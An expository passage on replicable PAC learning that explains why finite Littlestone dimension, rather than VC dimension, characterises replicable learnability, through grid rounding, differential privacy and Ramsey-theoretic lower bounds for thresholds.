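# Sample complexity of replicable PAC learning: why the Littlestone dimension replaces the VC dimension

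## What does a replicable learner have to do?

A replicable learning algorithm must, with high probability, produce the same classifier when it is run on two data sets from the same source with the same random seed. An ordinary learning algorithm will usually produce two slightly different classifiers, even when both are accurate. Ordinary learning is possible for classes of classifiers with a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, but replicable learning requires a finite Littlestone dimension, a measure from the theory of online prediction that can be infinite even when the VC dimension is 1.

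*Reproducibility in Learning* (Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the definition and motivated it with the replication crisis in the empirical sciences. The paper cites the biotechnology company Amgen, which could replicate only 6 of 53 landmark studies in haematology and oncology, and a 2016 survey of 1,500 researchers in which 70% had tried and failed to replicate someone else's finding. Most remedies concern how scientists collect and report results, but the paper proposes making replicability a provable property of the algorithm.

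### Ordinary PAC learning

Replicable learning builds on the probably approximately correct (PAC) model, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. A hypothesis is a function that gives every point in a domain X (such as patients, e-mails or numbers) the label 0 or 1. A hypothesis class is a set of such functions. An unknown distribution generates the points, an unknown target function from the class labels them, and the learner receives n independent labelled examples. It then returns a classifier, whose error is the probability that it mislabels a fresh point from the same distribution.

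In *Closure Properties for Private Classification and Online Prediction*, Alon, Beimel and colleagues (2020) define an (α, β)-accurate PAC learner as one that, for every target in the class and every distribution on the points, returns a classifier with error at most α with probability at least 1 − β. A proper learner always returns a member of the class, while an improper one may return any function. The sample complexity of a class is the smallest number of examples n with which some learner can meet this guarantee.

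All this describes the realizable case, in which some hypothesis in the class labels the data without error. In the agnostic case, the labels can be arbitrary, including noisy, and the learner's error may exceed that of the best hypothesis in the class by at most α.

Ordinary learning can require very little data. Suppose the points are real numbers and the class consists of the threshold functions, which are 0 below some cut point and 1 from it on. A simple learner puts its cut at the smallest example with label 1, or returns the all-0 function if it has seen no such example. Its mistakes all lie between the true cut and its own. Their total probability exceeds α only if none of the n examples fell in the first stretch of probability α above the true cut, which happens with probability at most (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ e^(−αn). This bound falls to β once n reaches ln(1/β)/α. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.01,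 47 examples are enough for any distribution, even though the class is infinite.

The general rule has the same shape. With v for the VC dimension, which is 1 for thresholds, the optimal sample complexity in the realizable case is of order

(v + log(1/β)) / α,

as Larsen, Mathiasen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Replicable Realizable PAC Learning*, summarise decades of work on the question. In the agnostic case a sample of order (v + log(1/β))/α² suffices, by a bound that Alon and colleagues quote. The extra factor 1/α comes from noise: a single mistake no longer rules a hypothesis out, so the learner has to estimate error rates and compare them. Neither formula contains the number of hypotheses. A class with infinitely many members is learnable as long as v is finite, and if v is infinite no sample size will do.

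### The definition of replicability

It is easy to make a learner either accurate or replicable, but hard to make it both. The threshold learner above is accurate but not replicable. If the points are uniform on an interval, two independent samples almost surely have different smallest examples with label 1, so two runs almost surely return different cuts. An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the all-0 function is perfectly replicable but learns nothing.

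Write A(S; r) for the output of algorithm A on the sample S with the seed r, a string of random bits that fixes all the algorithm's internal choices. Impagliazzo and colleagues define A to be ρ-replicable if, for every distribution,

Pr[ A(S₁; r) = A(S₂; r) ] ≥ 1 − ρ,

where S₁ and S₂ are independent samples of n examples from that distribution and r is one random seed that both runs use. (Their 2022 paper has the word "reproducible". They switched to "replicable" afterwards, to match the terminology of the Association for Computing Machinery.) They also point out that Ghazi, Kumar and Manurangsi had independently arrived at a notion that is equivalent up to polynomial factors, under the name pseudo-global stability.

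*Strictly Replicable Realizable Learning* (Zhang, 2026) gives the most explicit version of the definition for learning. It sets two separate conditions that must hold for every realizable distribution: the error exceeds α with probability at most β, and two runs with the same seed output different classifiers with probability at most ρ. Two classifiers count as different if they disagree at any point of the domain, even if they disagree only on a set of probability zero and no test on fresh data could tell them apart.

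The two runs share the seed but use different data, because if they shared both, the second run would repeat the first and every computer program would pass. Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues (2023), in *Stability is Stable*, describe the intended use, in which one research team publishes its procedure together with the random choices it made, and a second team repeats the analysis on its own data set. If the results agree, the second team learns that the result did not depend on the first team's sample. Larsen and colleagues add that such a check would expose cherry-picked training data.

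On average, sharing the seed never makes two runs less likely to agree. Let q_r(z) be the probability, over random samples, that the algorithm returns z when it uses seed r. Two runs with the same seed r agree with probability Σ q_r(z)², and two runs with separate seeds r and r′ agree with probability Σ q_r(z)·q_r′(z). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of the second probability over pairs of seeds is at most the average of the first over single seeds. Impagliazzo and colleagues conclude that making all of the randomness public maximizes replicability.

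### A first replicable algorithm

The simplest example of the definition is estimating the bias p of a coin to within α. An ordinary estimator flips the coin n times and returns the fraction of heads. Two runs might return 0.5132 and 0.5127, which are both accurate but not equal.

Rounding the fraction of heads makes the two runs agree exactly for most coins, but not for all. Suppose the algorithm divides the number line into cells of width α and returns the midpoint of the cell that contains the fraction of heads. Rounding moves the answer by at most α/2, so the estimate is within α of p as long as the fraction of heads is within α/2 of p. For most values of p, both fractions land in the same cell, so the runs return the same estimate. But if p is on the boundary between two cells, each run's fraction falls on either side about equally often, and the runs disagree about half the time however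 large n is.

The remedy is to shift the whole grid by a random amount between 0 and α, drawn from the shared seed. Both runs then use the same grid, and whoever chooses the coin cannot know where the grid lines will be. Impagliazzo and colleagues use this method as a building block for many other algorithms.

1. The fraction of heads in one run has variance p(1 − p)/n, which is at most 1/(4n). The difference between two independent runs has variance at most 1/(2n), so the average distance between the two fractions is at most 1/√(2n).
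2. Given two fractions at distance t, a randomly shifted grid with spacing α has a line between them with probability at most t/α.
3. The two runs therefore straddle a grid line, and return different answers, with probability at most 1/(α√(2n)).

This is at most ρ when n ≥ 1/(2α²ρ²). Hoeffding's inequality (a standard bound on how far an average strays from its mean) guarantees the accuracy when n ≥ 2 ln(2/β)/α². Up to constants, replicability takes 1/(α²ρ²) flips, while accuracy alone takes log(1/β)/α².

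For α = 0.1 and β = 0.01, Hoeffding's inequality shows that 265 flips are enough for an ordinary estimate, while the formula above gives 500,000 for a replicable one with ρ = 0.01. Impagliazzo and colleagues instead require both fractions to lie within roughly αρ of p and allow a probability of 2β that this fails, which gives a bound of order log(1/β)/(α²(ρ − 2β)²). They also prove a lower bound of order 1/(α²ρ²), so better rounding cannot remove the factor of 1/ρ².

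Larsen and colleagues note that estimating a mean is impossible without the shared seed, and a short argument shows why for the coin. Suppose that two runs with independent seeds agreed with probability at least 1 − ρ for every bias p, where ρ is below one half. Then for each p a single output, the majority output, would have probability above one half. Changing p by a small amount changes the probability of any output by at most n times that amount, so coins with nearly equal biases must have the same majority output. Moving in small steps from p = 0 to p = 1 shows that all coins have the same one. The algorithm would therefore usually give the same answer for a coin that never lands heads as for one that always does, so it could not estimate the bias.

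This argument still applies to each fixed seed. The majority output must jump somewhere as p moves from 0 to 1, and two runs often disagree when p is near the jump. A shared seed helps because the jumps can occur at different places for different seeds. In the grid algorithm, they occur at the grid lines, whose positions vary with the seed, so the p of any given coin is rarely close to a grid line. *Replicability and Stability in Learning* (Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff, 2023) studies the variant without a fixed seed, known as global stability.

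As with the coin, every replicable algorithm has, for most seeds, one canonical output that it returns on nearly all samples. For the coin, this output is the midpoint of the cell that contains p. Since Σ q_r(z)² is at most the largest q_r(z), for at least 90% of seeds an algorithm with ρ = 0.01 must have an output with probability at least 90%. Once the seed is fixed, a replicable algorithm is therefore nearly a function of the distribution alone, and it uses the sample only to identify that distribution.

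Replicability limits overfitting. Suppose a replicable learner runs on a sample S of n examples, then runs again with the same seed on fresh data. The second classifier is independent of S, so S is a fair test set for it. With probability at least 1 − ρ, the two classifiers are the same function, so S is also a fair test set for the first, even though the learner trained on S. Impagliazzo and colleagues derive from this that a replicable learner's true error exceeds its training error by no more than √(ln(1/γ)/(2n)), except with probability ρ + γ, for any γ > 0. They also show how to turn a learner with a fixed ρ below 1/4 into one with any smaller ρ by using more data, so the exact value of ρ does not affect which classes are learnable.

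### The VC dimension and the Littlestone dimension

Rounding works for the coin because the possible answers lie on a line and good answers lie close together. A set of classifiers may have no such order. Whether a learner can reliably choose the same one from different samples depends on the structure of the class, which two numbers describe.

The VC dimension v is the size of the largest set of points that the class shatters. The class shatters a set of k points if its hypotheses produce all 2ᵏ patterns of 0s and 1s on those points. If the class shatters arbitrarily large sets, v is infinite.

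*Stability and List-Replicability for Agnostic Learners* (2025) describes the Littlestone dimension d as a relaxation of the VC dimension, with decision trees in place of sets. Each internal node of a complete binary tree holds a point of the domain, and the two branches below it correspond to the labels 0 and 1. Each path from the root to a leaf is then a list of labelled points. The class shatters the tree if, for every path, some hypothesis in the class gives exactly those labels, and d is the depth of the deepest complete tree that the class shatters. The only difference from the VC dimension is that the next point may depend on the earlier labels.

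Thresholds show how far apart the two dimensions can be. Let the domain be the points 1, 2, …, N, and let the cut be any of 1, 2, …, N + 1, where the cut N + 1 gives the function that is 0 everywhere. This class of N + 1 functions shatters any single point but no pair, because a threshold that is 1 at the smaller point cannot be 0 at the larger one. Its VC dimension v is therefore 1 for every N.

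To find the Littlestone dimension d, take N = 1023, which gives 1,024 cuts, and build the tree by binary search. The root is the point 512. Label 1 means that the cut is one of 1 to 512, and label 0 means that it is one of 513 to 1,024. The next point is 256 on the first branch and 768 on the second, and either label again leaves half of the remaining cuts. After ten labels exactly one cut remains, so the tree has depth 10 and each of its 1,024 paths matches a hypothesis. A tree of depth 11 would have 2,048 paths. Each path would need its own hypothesis, because two different paths give opposite labels to the point where they split, and there are only 1,024 hypotheses. So d = 10. For general N, the same reasoning gives d = ⌊log₂(N + 1)⌋.

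Two inequalities hold for every class. If a class shatters the set {x₁, …, x_v}, it also shatters the tree that asks about x₁ at the root, about x₂ at every node of the next level, and so on; hence v ≤ d. The counting argument for thresholds applies to any class with M members, since a tree of depth d has 2ᵈ paths and each needs a hypothesis of its own; hence d ≤ log₂ M. Together,

v ≤ d ≤ log₂ M.

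The Littlestone dimension d is also the exact number of mistakes that the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case in online prediction. In this setting, points arrive one at a time, and the learner predicts each label before seeing the true one. It has no training sample, and the points need not come from a distribution. The only assumption is that some hypothesis in the class fits all the labels. Nick Littlestone, after whom the dimension is named, proved this result in the 1980s, and constructions of replicable learners use it.

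An adversary can force d mistakes by walking down a shattered tree, presenting the point at each node and declaring every prediction wrong. Some hypothesis fits whichever path results. The learner can make at most d mistakes by keeping the set of hypotheses that fit all labels so far. When a point x arrives, the learner splits this set by the label each hypothesis gives x, and predicts the label whose part has the larger Littlestone dimension. The two parts cannot both have the dimension of the whole set, because joining their trees under a root labeled x would then give a shattered tree one level deeper than that dimension allows. Every mistake therefore lowers the dimension of the remaining set by at least one, and at dimension 0 only one hypothesis remains.

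For thresholds on the real line, the adversary can always ask about another point between the largest point labeled 0 and the smallest point labeled 1, so d = ∞ even though v = 1. Infinite classes can also have a small d. Alon and colleagues give the example of all lines in 100-dimensional space, where a point has label 1 if it lies on the line. A learner can predict 0 until a mistake reveals one point of the line, then predict 0 at every other point until a second mistake reveals another. It then knows the line, so d is at most 2. Their paper gives the value as 1, but it must be 2, since lines can label two points in all four ways and v is already 2. They also observe that, more generally, classes defined by polynomial equations of bounded degree have finite Littlestone dimension, while classes defined by polynomial inequalities may have infinite Littlestone dimension and finite v.

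| Class | v | d | log₂ M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds on 1,023 points | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Thresholds on the real line | 1 | ∞ | ∞ |
| Half-planes in the plane | 3 | ∞ | ∞ |
| Lines in 100-dimensional space | 2 | 2 | ∞ |
| All functions on k points | k | k | k |

### The main theorem

The proofs also use differential privacy, a second kind of stability, which protects the people whose records are in a data set. *A Unified Characterization of Private Learnability via Graph Theory* (Alon, Moran and colleagues, 2023) defines a randomised learner A as (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets S and S′ that differ in a single example and any set E of possible outputs, Pr[A(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ E] + δ. Typically ε is a small constant such as 0.1 and δ is tiny compared with 1/n. When δ is above zero, this is called approximate differential privacy.

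In 2022 Impagliazzo and colleagues left open whether some invariant of a class determines if it can be learned replicably, as the VC dimension does for PAC learning. The Littlestone dimension turned out to be that invariant. Larsen and colleagues explain why a replicably learnable class must have finite Littlestone dimension. Bun and colleagues showed that a replicable learner yields an approximately private one, and *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (2018) proved that privately learnable classes have this property. Conversely, Bun and colleagues give an explicit sample bound for every class of finite Littlestone dimension, and *Replicable Composition* (2026) derives such a bound from a general result.

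Say that a class is replicably PAC learnable if, for all α, β and ρ between 0 and 1, there are a sample size n and an algorithm that is (α, β)-accurate and ρ-replicable on every realizable distribution. Then:

*A hypothesis class is replicably PAC learnable if and only if its Littlestone dimension d is finite.*

For thresholds on the real line, 47 examples give an ordinary learner an error of at most 0.1 with probability 99%. If the learner must also be replicable with ρ = 0.01, no finite number of examples is enough.

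## Why is a finite VC dimension not enough?

Thresholds on the real line have VC dimension 1, and if the points are uniform between 0 and 1, the grid rounding that works for the coin also learns them replicably. Different samples lead to slightly different cut points, so the learner rounds its cut to a randomly shifted grid with spacing α. Rounding moves the cut past at most α/2 of the probability, and with enough examples, two runs with the same seed usually end on the same value.

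This works because length and probability coincide for uniform points. In general the learner does not know the marginal, the distribution of the unlabelled points. Suppose that all the points lie in an interval of length α/1000, with the true cut in the middle. The grid usually has no value inside that interval, so the rounded cut falls outside it, and the classifier gives every point the same label. Its error is then 1/2. A finer grid only moves the trouble to shorter intervals. The learner could instead fit the grid to its own sample, for example by placing a line at every tenth example, but then two runs would use two different grids. (A learner that knows the marginal does not have this problem.)

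On a finite domain of N ordered points, two runs can share a grid if they agree on its spacing. They need to consider only about log₂ N spacings: 1, 2, 4 and so on up to N. Agreeing on one again means choosing replicably from an ordered set, but this set has about log₂ N elements instead of N. Repeating this step leaves about log₂ log₂ N elements, and so on. The number of rounds until almost nothing is left to choose is the iterated logarithm log* N, the number of times one must take base-2 logarithms to bring N down to 1. For N = 65,536 it is 4, since the successive logarithms are 16, 4, 2 and 1.

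Impagliazzo and colleagues use a similar recursion to find an approximate median, a point with close to half of the probability on each side. Their algorithm combines a rough but replicable median with an accurate but non-replicable one. The sample bound contains the factor (3/τ²)^(log* |X|), where X is the set of possible values and τ is the allowed error of the median. This factor is finite for every finite X, but the recursion does not terminate when X is infinite.

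The failure of the grid method does not prove that the task is impossible, because a learner could use another method, and an improper learner need not even return a threshold. The known proof of impossibility uses differential privacy. Every replicable learner can be converted into a differentially private one with a small increase in sample size, and differentially private learners for thresholds need more and more examples as the domain grows. A theorem from mathematical logic then extends the result from thresholds to every class with infinite Littlestone dimension.

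### From a replicable learner to a private one

A replicable learner is not automatically private. As Impagliazzo and colleagues point out, replicability applies only when the whole sample is replaced by another from the same distribution. Privacy must hold when one example changes in any possible data set, including one that no distribution would plausibly generate. On such a data set, a single person's record might decide what a replicable learner returns.

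The remedy is to run the learner many times and release only a classifier that it returns often. *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) introduced this idea for globally stable learners, which have no shared seed and return one particular accurate classifier with some fixed probability η. Running such a learner about 1/η times makes that classifier likely to appear. The procedure then privately publishes a short list of frequent classifiers and uses fresh examples to choose an accurate one. *User-Level Private Learning via Correlated Sampling* (2021) adapted the procedure to pseudo-global stability, which is essentially replicability, and Bun and colleagues extended it from PAC learning to statistical tasks in general.

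Their version starts from a learner that uses n examples, is 0.01-replicable and fails with probability at most β.

1. Draw O(log(1/β)) independent seeds.
2. For each seed, collect O(log(1/δ)/ε + log(1/β)) separate batches of n fresh examples. Run the learner on every batch with that seed.
3. Put all the resulting classifiers in one list, and use a private selection algorithm to release one that is nearly as frequent as the most frequent.

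Private selection, a standard tool, provides an (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm that always returns an element occurring at most c·log(1/δ)/ε fewer times than the most frequent one, for some constant c. A typical method adds random noise of size about 1/ε to each count, which hides a change of one. It must also avoid releasing a classifier that is on the list only because of one person's data, so it releases only classifiers whose noisy count exceeds a cutoff t. Noise lifts a count of one above t with probability about e^(−εt), which falls to δ when t is about ln(1/δ)/ε. A classifier therefore needs roughly that many occurrences before the algorithm can safely release it.

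The whole procedure is private for any data set, whether or not the learner is replicable. Each example belongs to one batch, so changing it alters at most one classifier on the list, and the selection algorithm hides a change of one entry.

Replicability makes the released classifier accurate. At ρ = 0.01, at least 90% of seeds have a canonical output, so the chance that none of log₁₀(4/β) seeds has one is at most β/4. A seed that has one produces the same classifier on most of its batches. With suitable constants, this classifier occurs at least 2c(log(1/δ)/ε + log(1/β)) times, except with probability at most β/4. The selection algorithm then returns a classifier that occurs at least half as often. Inaccurate classifiers rarely reach that count, because on average only a fraction β of the runs produce one. By Markov's inequality, the probability that there are enough inaccurate outputs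 in total to reach it is of order β·log(1/β).

Multiplying the seeds, the batches per seed and the examples per batch gives the total cost:

n · O( log(1/δ)·log(1/β)/ε + log²(1/β) ).

For a fixed β, the overhead grows linearly in 1/ε and logarithmically in 1/δ. Once the privacy term dominates, halving ε doubles the sample size, as does reducing δ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹².

The conversion also works for values other than 0.01. *Statistical Indistinguishability of Learning Algorithms* (2023) gives a version for every ρ below 1, as long as α < 1/2 and β < (1 − √(2ρ/(1 + ρ)))². For ρ = 1/2, β must be below about 0.034. The sample size grows by a factor polynomial in 1/ε, log(1/δ), log(1/β′) and 1/α′, where β′ is the failure probability of the private learner and α′ is the extra error it may make.

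### Private learning of thresholds

Without privacy, the number of examples needed to learn thresholds on N points does not depend on N. With pure privacy (δ = 0), it must grow in proportion to log N, a result of Feldman and Xiao that *Privately Learning Thresholds* (2019) recounts.

Approximate privacy requires fewer examples than pure privacy, and for some years it was unclear whether the number had to depend on N at all. *Differentially Private Release and Learning of Threshold Functions* (2015) proved that a proper learner needs at least order log* N examples, so it cannot exist on an infinite domain. This result does not cover improper learners, which can return any of the 2ᴺ functions on the domain. A replicable learner may also be improper, so an impossibility proof has to cover that case.

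Alon, Livni, Malliaris and Moran closed the gap in *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension*:

*Suppose a (0.1, δ)-differentially private learner for thresholds on N points has error at most 1/16 with probability at least 15/16, and δ is at most a small constant times 1/(m² log m). Then m is at least a constant times log* N.*

The proof works with fixed data sets instead of distributions. This loses little, because any private PAC learner can be turned into one that fits every realizable data set with error at most 1/16, with the same confidence and privacy, using nine times as many examples. The rest of the proof shows that there is a large set of points on which the learner behaves very simply, and that privacy limits how large such a set can be.

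### Making the learner depend only on order

An arbitrary learner might use the points in strange ways, such as treating even and odd numbers differently or choosing cuts at multiples of 1,000 more often than others. Ramsey's theorem implies that, for any learner, there is a subset of the domain on which such differences have almost no effect.

By Ramsey's theorem, any six people include three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. More generally, suppose that every group of t elements of a set has one of finitely many colours. If the set is large enough, it has a subset of any desired size in which all groups of t elements have the same colour.

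Here each group has m + 1 points, and its colour is a list of m + 1 numbers, one for each point in increasing order. To compute the number for a point, we leave that point out, label the lower half of the remaining m points 0 and the upper half 1 (m is even), and run the learner on this sample. The number is the probability that the learner's output gives the omitted point the label 1, rounded to the nearest multiple of 1/(100m). At most (100m + 1)^(m+1) colours are possible.

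Ramsey's theorem now gives a large set K in which every group of m + 1 points has the same list, say p₀, p₁, …, p_m. If a sample consists of m points from K with the same balanced labels, and x is any other point of K with i sample points below it, then x and the sample form such a group. The learner therefore gives x the label 1 with probability p_i, up to the rounding. This probability depends only on the position of x in the order, not on the actual values of the points.

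The price is the size of K. A quantitative version of Ramsey's theorem by Erdős and Rado guarantees that K has at least

log^(m)(N) / 2^(O(m log m))

points, where log^(m) stands for taking the logarithm m times. Enlarging the groups by one element costs one more logarithm, and the size of the groups grows with the sample. This is why the final bound involves log* N. In an infinite domain, K can be as large as one likes.

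### The contradiction with privacy

For an accurate learner, the list p₀, …, p_m must contain a jump. The learner's expected error on a balanced sample is at most 1/16 + 1/16 = 1/8. It therefore assigns label 1 with probability at least 3/4 to some example labeled 1, and with probability at most 1/4 to some example labeled 0.

These are points inside the sample, while the numbers p_i describe points outside it. Moving one example to a neighbouring point leaves its old position outside the sample, and by privacy this changes the probability of any event by at most a factor of e^0.1 and an additive δ. So some p_i is at most about 1/3, and a later one is at least about 2/3. There are at most m steps between them, so for some i, p_i exceeds p_(i−1) by at least 1/(4m).

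Suppose i − 1 examples lie at the lower end of K, m − i lie at the upper end, and the remaining example can be anywhere in the wide gap between them. Let S_x be the sample where this example is at x. On S_x, the learner assigns label 1 to a point in the gap with probability about p_(i−1) if the point is below x, and about p_i if it is above x. This probability therefore has a small step exactly at x. But any two of these samples differ in one example, so privacy requires the learner's output distributions on them to be nearly indistinguishable.

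This is no contradiction for a single output, since a step of 1/(4m) is hard to detect. But suppose an observer receives D independent outputs of the learner on S_x and tries to find x by binary search. The observer computes the fraction of outputs that label the middle point of the gap 1, and compares it with the level halfway between p_(i−1) and p_i. If the fraction is higher, x lies in the lower half, and otherwise in the upper half, and the search continues in that half. The observer needs D of order m² log T outputs to get T comparisons right, and T comparisons distinguish 2ᵀ positions.

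Privacy weakens when the learner runs repeatedly, but only at a controlled rate: D outputs together satisfy the definition with 0.1D in place of ε and Dδ in place of δ. For each possible position, the search ends there with probability at least 2/3 if the moving example really is there. With δ small enough, it must then also end there with probability at least ½·e^(−0.1D) when the example is anywhere else. The search can end in only one place at a time, so these probabilities add up to at most 1:

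2ᵀ · ½ · e^(−0.1D) ≤ 1.

Since D grows only with the logarithm of T, this inequality fails once T is large. The proof concludes that K has at most 2^(O(m² log² m)) points. Comparing this with the lower bound on the size of K gives

log^(m)(N) ≤ 2^(O(m² log² m)).

Taking the logarithm another log* m + O(1) times brings the right-hand side down to 1. So log* N ≤ m + log* m + O(1), and m must therefore be at least of order log* N.

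### A wider range of δ

The condition on δ comes from the binary search, which uses D outputs. Their combined δ is Dδ, which stays small only if δ is below about 1/(m² log m). Dharangutte and Sanyal (2026), in *New Lower Bounds for Private PAC Learning*, proved the same log* N bound for every δ up to c/m, where c is a universal constant. This range covers nearly all useful values of δ, because an algorithm that publishes one of its m examples at random satisfies the privacy definition with δ = 1/m.

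Their colouring is simpler. For each group of m + 1 points, it records only the first place where the list of probabilities rises by at least κ/m, for a fixed constant κ, so it needs only m colours. In the set that Ramsey's theorem provides, the rise always occurs at the same place, and the moving example again has many possible positions. For any two positions x < y, the probability that the learner labels y as 1 on the sample S_x exceeds the probability that it labels x as 1 on the sample S_y by at least κ/m.

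To bound the number s of positions, Dharangutte and Sanyal compare all pairs at once, without any repeated runs. They number the positions from 1 to s, divide the gap for each pair i < j by j − i, and sum the results. After an allowance of δ per pair, the sum is at least (κ/m − δ)·s·(ln s − 1). Privacy and the discrete Hilbert inequality, a classical bound on sums with such denominators, together keep the same sum below π·e^0.05·s. If δ is at most κ/(2m), then ln s is at most of order m, so the moving example has at most e^(O(m)) positions. The argument then ends as before and shows that a PAC learner with m examples and δ ≤ c/(9m) satisfies log* N ≤ 18m + C, where C is a universal constant.

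### Thresholds inside every class of large Littlestone dimension

The argument so far covers only thresholds, but it extends to other classes because every class with a large Littlestone dimension contains thresholds. A class contains thresholds on N points if there are points x₁, …, x_N on which its hypotheses produce all N + 1 patterns of the form 0…01…1, including all 0s and all 1s. The points need no natural order. If the hypotheses are sets of people, for example, the N people can be lined up in any order such that, for every place in the line, including both ends, some hypothesis contains everyone after that place and no one before it.

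*A class of Littlestone dimension d contains thresholds on at least ⌊log₂ d⌋ points.*

Saharon Shelah proved a qualitative form of this theorem in 1978, and Wilfrid Hodges later gave explicit bounds. Both worked in model theory, the branch of logic that studies which structures satisfy a given set of axioms. In 2018, Hunter Chase and James Freitag noticed that the Littlestone dimension equals a rank that Shelah had used. *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* contains an elementary proof, which begins with a fact about trees.

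If each internal node of a complete binary tree of depth p + q − 1 is red or blue, the tree contains a red subtree of depth p or a blue subtree of depth q. A subtree here may skip levels, but each of its internal nodes must continue into both branches. Suppose the root is red. If p = 1, the root alone is enough. If p > 1, then by induction each of the root's two branches contains a blue subtree of depth q or a red subtree of depth p − 1. If either branch contains the blue subtree, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the two red subtrees join under the root to form a red subtree of depth p. The case of a blue root is symmetric.

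Now suppose that the class shatters a tree of depth 2ᴺ − 1. The claim is that it contains thresholds on N points. For N = 1 this is immediate, since the tree has one point that can receive either label. For larger N, the thresholds come one point at a time:

1. Pick any hypothesis h in the class. Colour a node red if h gives its point the label 1, and blue if h gives it the label 0.
2. Since 2ᴺ − 1 = 2ᴺ⁻¹ + 2ᴺ⁻¹ − 1, there is a subtree of depth 2ᴺ⁻¹ in a single colour. Suppose it is red, and let x be the point at its root.
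3. Keep only the hypotheses that give x the label 0. They shatter the branch below x on that side, which has depth 2ᴺ⁻¹ − 1. By induction, they contain thresholds on N − 1 points of this branch.
4. Put x in front of these points and add h to the hypotheses. The earlier hypotheses all give x the label 0, while h gives the label 1 to x and to every other point. Together they form thresholds on N points.

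If the subtree is blue, we keep the hypotheses that label x as 1, put x at the end of the row, and use h as the function that is 0 everywhere.

A class with Littlestone dimension d = 1023 therefore contains thresholds on 10 points, and a class with infinite d contains thresholds on any finite number of points. The converse also holds, because thresholds on N points have Littlestone dimension ⌊log₂(N + 1)⌋. So a class has infinite Littlestone dimension exactly when it contains thresholds on arbitrarily many points. Its VC dimension can still be finite, because thresholds on any number of points have VC dimension only 1.

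### What follows for replicable learners

Suppose some class has a 0.01-replicable learner that uses n examples and has error at most 1/16 and a small constant failure probability β. The same learner works for any thresholds inside the class, because we can restrict the marginal to their points and the targets to their hypotheses. The conversion with ε = 0.1 then gives a private learner for these thresholds that uses m = O(n log(1/δ)) examples.

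The value of δ needs some care, because the threshold theorem requires δ to shrink as m grows, while m itself grows as δ shrinks. Taking δ as a small constant times 1/n² resolves this. The private sample size is then O(n log n), and for large n the chosen δ lies within the range of Dharangutte and Sanyal. With the older condition, δ of order 1/n³ would do, which changes log(1/δ) only by a constant factor. The wider range is therefore a real advance for private learning but hardly affects replicable learning. Either way, if the class contains thresholds on N points, then

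log* N ≤ O(n log n).

If d is infinite, N can be arbitrarily large while n stays fixed, so log* N eventually exceeds any bound and no sample size is enough. This proves one half of the main theorem, that *a replicably PAC learnable class has finite Littlestone dimension.* The obstacle already appears at an error of 1/16, and it remains when less agreement is required. By the conversion for general ρ, a class with infinite d has no ρ-replicable learner, even for ρ = 1/2, that achieves this error with a failure probability below 0.034.

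For thresholds on the natural numbers, the result means that every initial segment 1, …, N has a replicable learner, but no single sample size works for all segments. An ordinary learner can use the same sample size for every segment because it may output any of the many equally good cuts.

Going through privacy is convenient, but this kind of impossibility can also be proved directly. *Stability and List-Replicability for Agnostic Learners* does so for list-replicable learners. These learners have no shared seed, but with high probability they must return a classifier from a short list of accurate ones, and the list depends only on the distribution. The proof uses the same Ramsey step and establishes a jump of at least 1/(2n) between neighbouring positions.

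The rest of the proof uses a counting argument instead of privacy. Running the learner repeatedly and returning the most frequent output makes its failure probability far smaller than the jump. For most samples from the distribution, the probability that the output labels a point 1 is then almost exactly a weighted average of L fixed functions, where L is the length of the list. At the precision of the jump, only a limited number of these averages are distinct, and this number does not grow with the domain. On a large enough domain, two samples with the moving example at different positions must therefore have nearly the same average. But the jump forces the probabilities for these two samples to differ at some point, which is a contradiction. The result holds even if the list may grow longer as the required error shrinks, a case that earlier work on global stability had left open.

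For finite d, the chain of arguments gives a lower bound on the number of examples, but a very weak one. The class contains thresholds on about log₂ d points, and taking one logarithm lowers log* by only 1. A private learner therefore needs at least of order log* d examples. For a replicable learner, the conversion costs a further logarithm, so the exact conclusion is

n log n ≥ c · log* d

for some constant c > 0, or n of order at least log* d / log log* d. A replicable learner is also an ordinary PAC learner, so it needs of order v examples as well, and for particular classes much stronger bounds are known.

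The log* d lower bound grows so slowly that it barely constrains the sample complexity of any concrete finite class. When d = 2^65,536, a number with almost 20,000 digits, log* d is only 5.

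## How does a finite Littlestone dimension make replicable learning possible?

Replicable learning is easiest when the learner can identify the target after a single mistake. One example is the class, over an infinite domain, that contains the function that is 0 everywhere and, for every point a, the function that is 1 at a and 0 everywhere else. Its VC dimension v is 1, as it is for thresholds. Its Littlestone dimension d is also 1, because the label 1 at any point leaves only one hypothesis.

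An ordinary learner can return the all-0 function if every example has label 0. If some example has label 1, that example is the target point a, and the learner returns the function that is 1 only at a. As with thresholds, 47 examples are enough for α = 0.1 and β = 0.01. But this learner is not replicable. If a has probability 1/n, a sample of n examples contains a about 63% of the time, so two runs return different classifiers about 47% of the time.

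A random cut-off removes the problem:

1. Draw a cut-off t uniformly between 0 and α/2 from the shared seed.
2. Compute the fraction of examples with label 1.
3. If the fraction exceeds t, return the function that is 1 at the revealed point only. Otherwise return the all-0 function.

Let p be the probability of the target point. The all-0 function has error p, so the learner fails only if p > α and the fraction is at most α/2. This has probability at most e^(−αn/8), which is at most β once n reaches 8 ln(1/β)/α.

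Two runs return different classifiers only if t lies between their two fractions. The average distance between the fractions is at most √(2p/n), and t is uniform on an interval of length α/2. For p ≤ α, the runs therefore disagree with probability at most √(8/(αn)), which is at most ρ when n ≥ 8/(αρ²). The same n is enough for p > α, because both fractions then almost always exceed α/2. For α = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, n = 800,000 examples are enough, regardless of the size of the domain.

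Both runs choose between the same two candidates, the all-0 function and the target. With a larger d, a learner can make several mistakes before it identifies the target, and its hypotheses along the way depend on its sample.

### The Standard Optimal Algorithm

The optimal online learner from the first section is called the Standard Optimal Algorithm (SOA). It predicts whichever label leaves the larger Littlestone dimension. To learn from a sample S, we can feed the algorithm the examples one by one and then stop. Its predictions for every possible next point form a classifier, which we call SOA(S).

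This classifier labels all of S correctly, since the algorithm keeps only hypotheses that do. If the algorithm has made d mistakes on correctly labelled examples, SOA(S) is exactly the target. Otherwise the two would differ at some point, and presenting that point would cause a (d + 1)th mistake.

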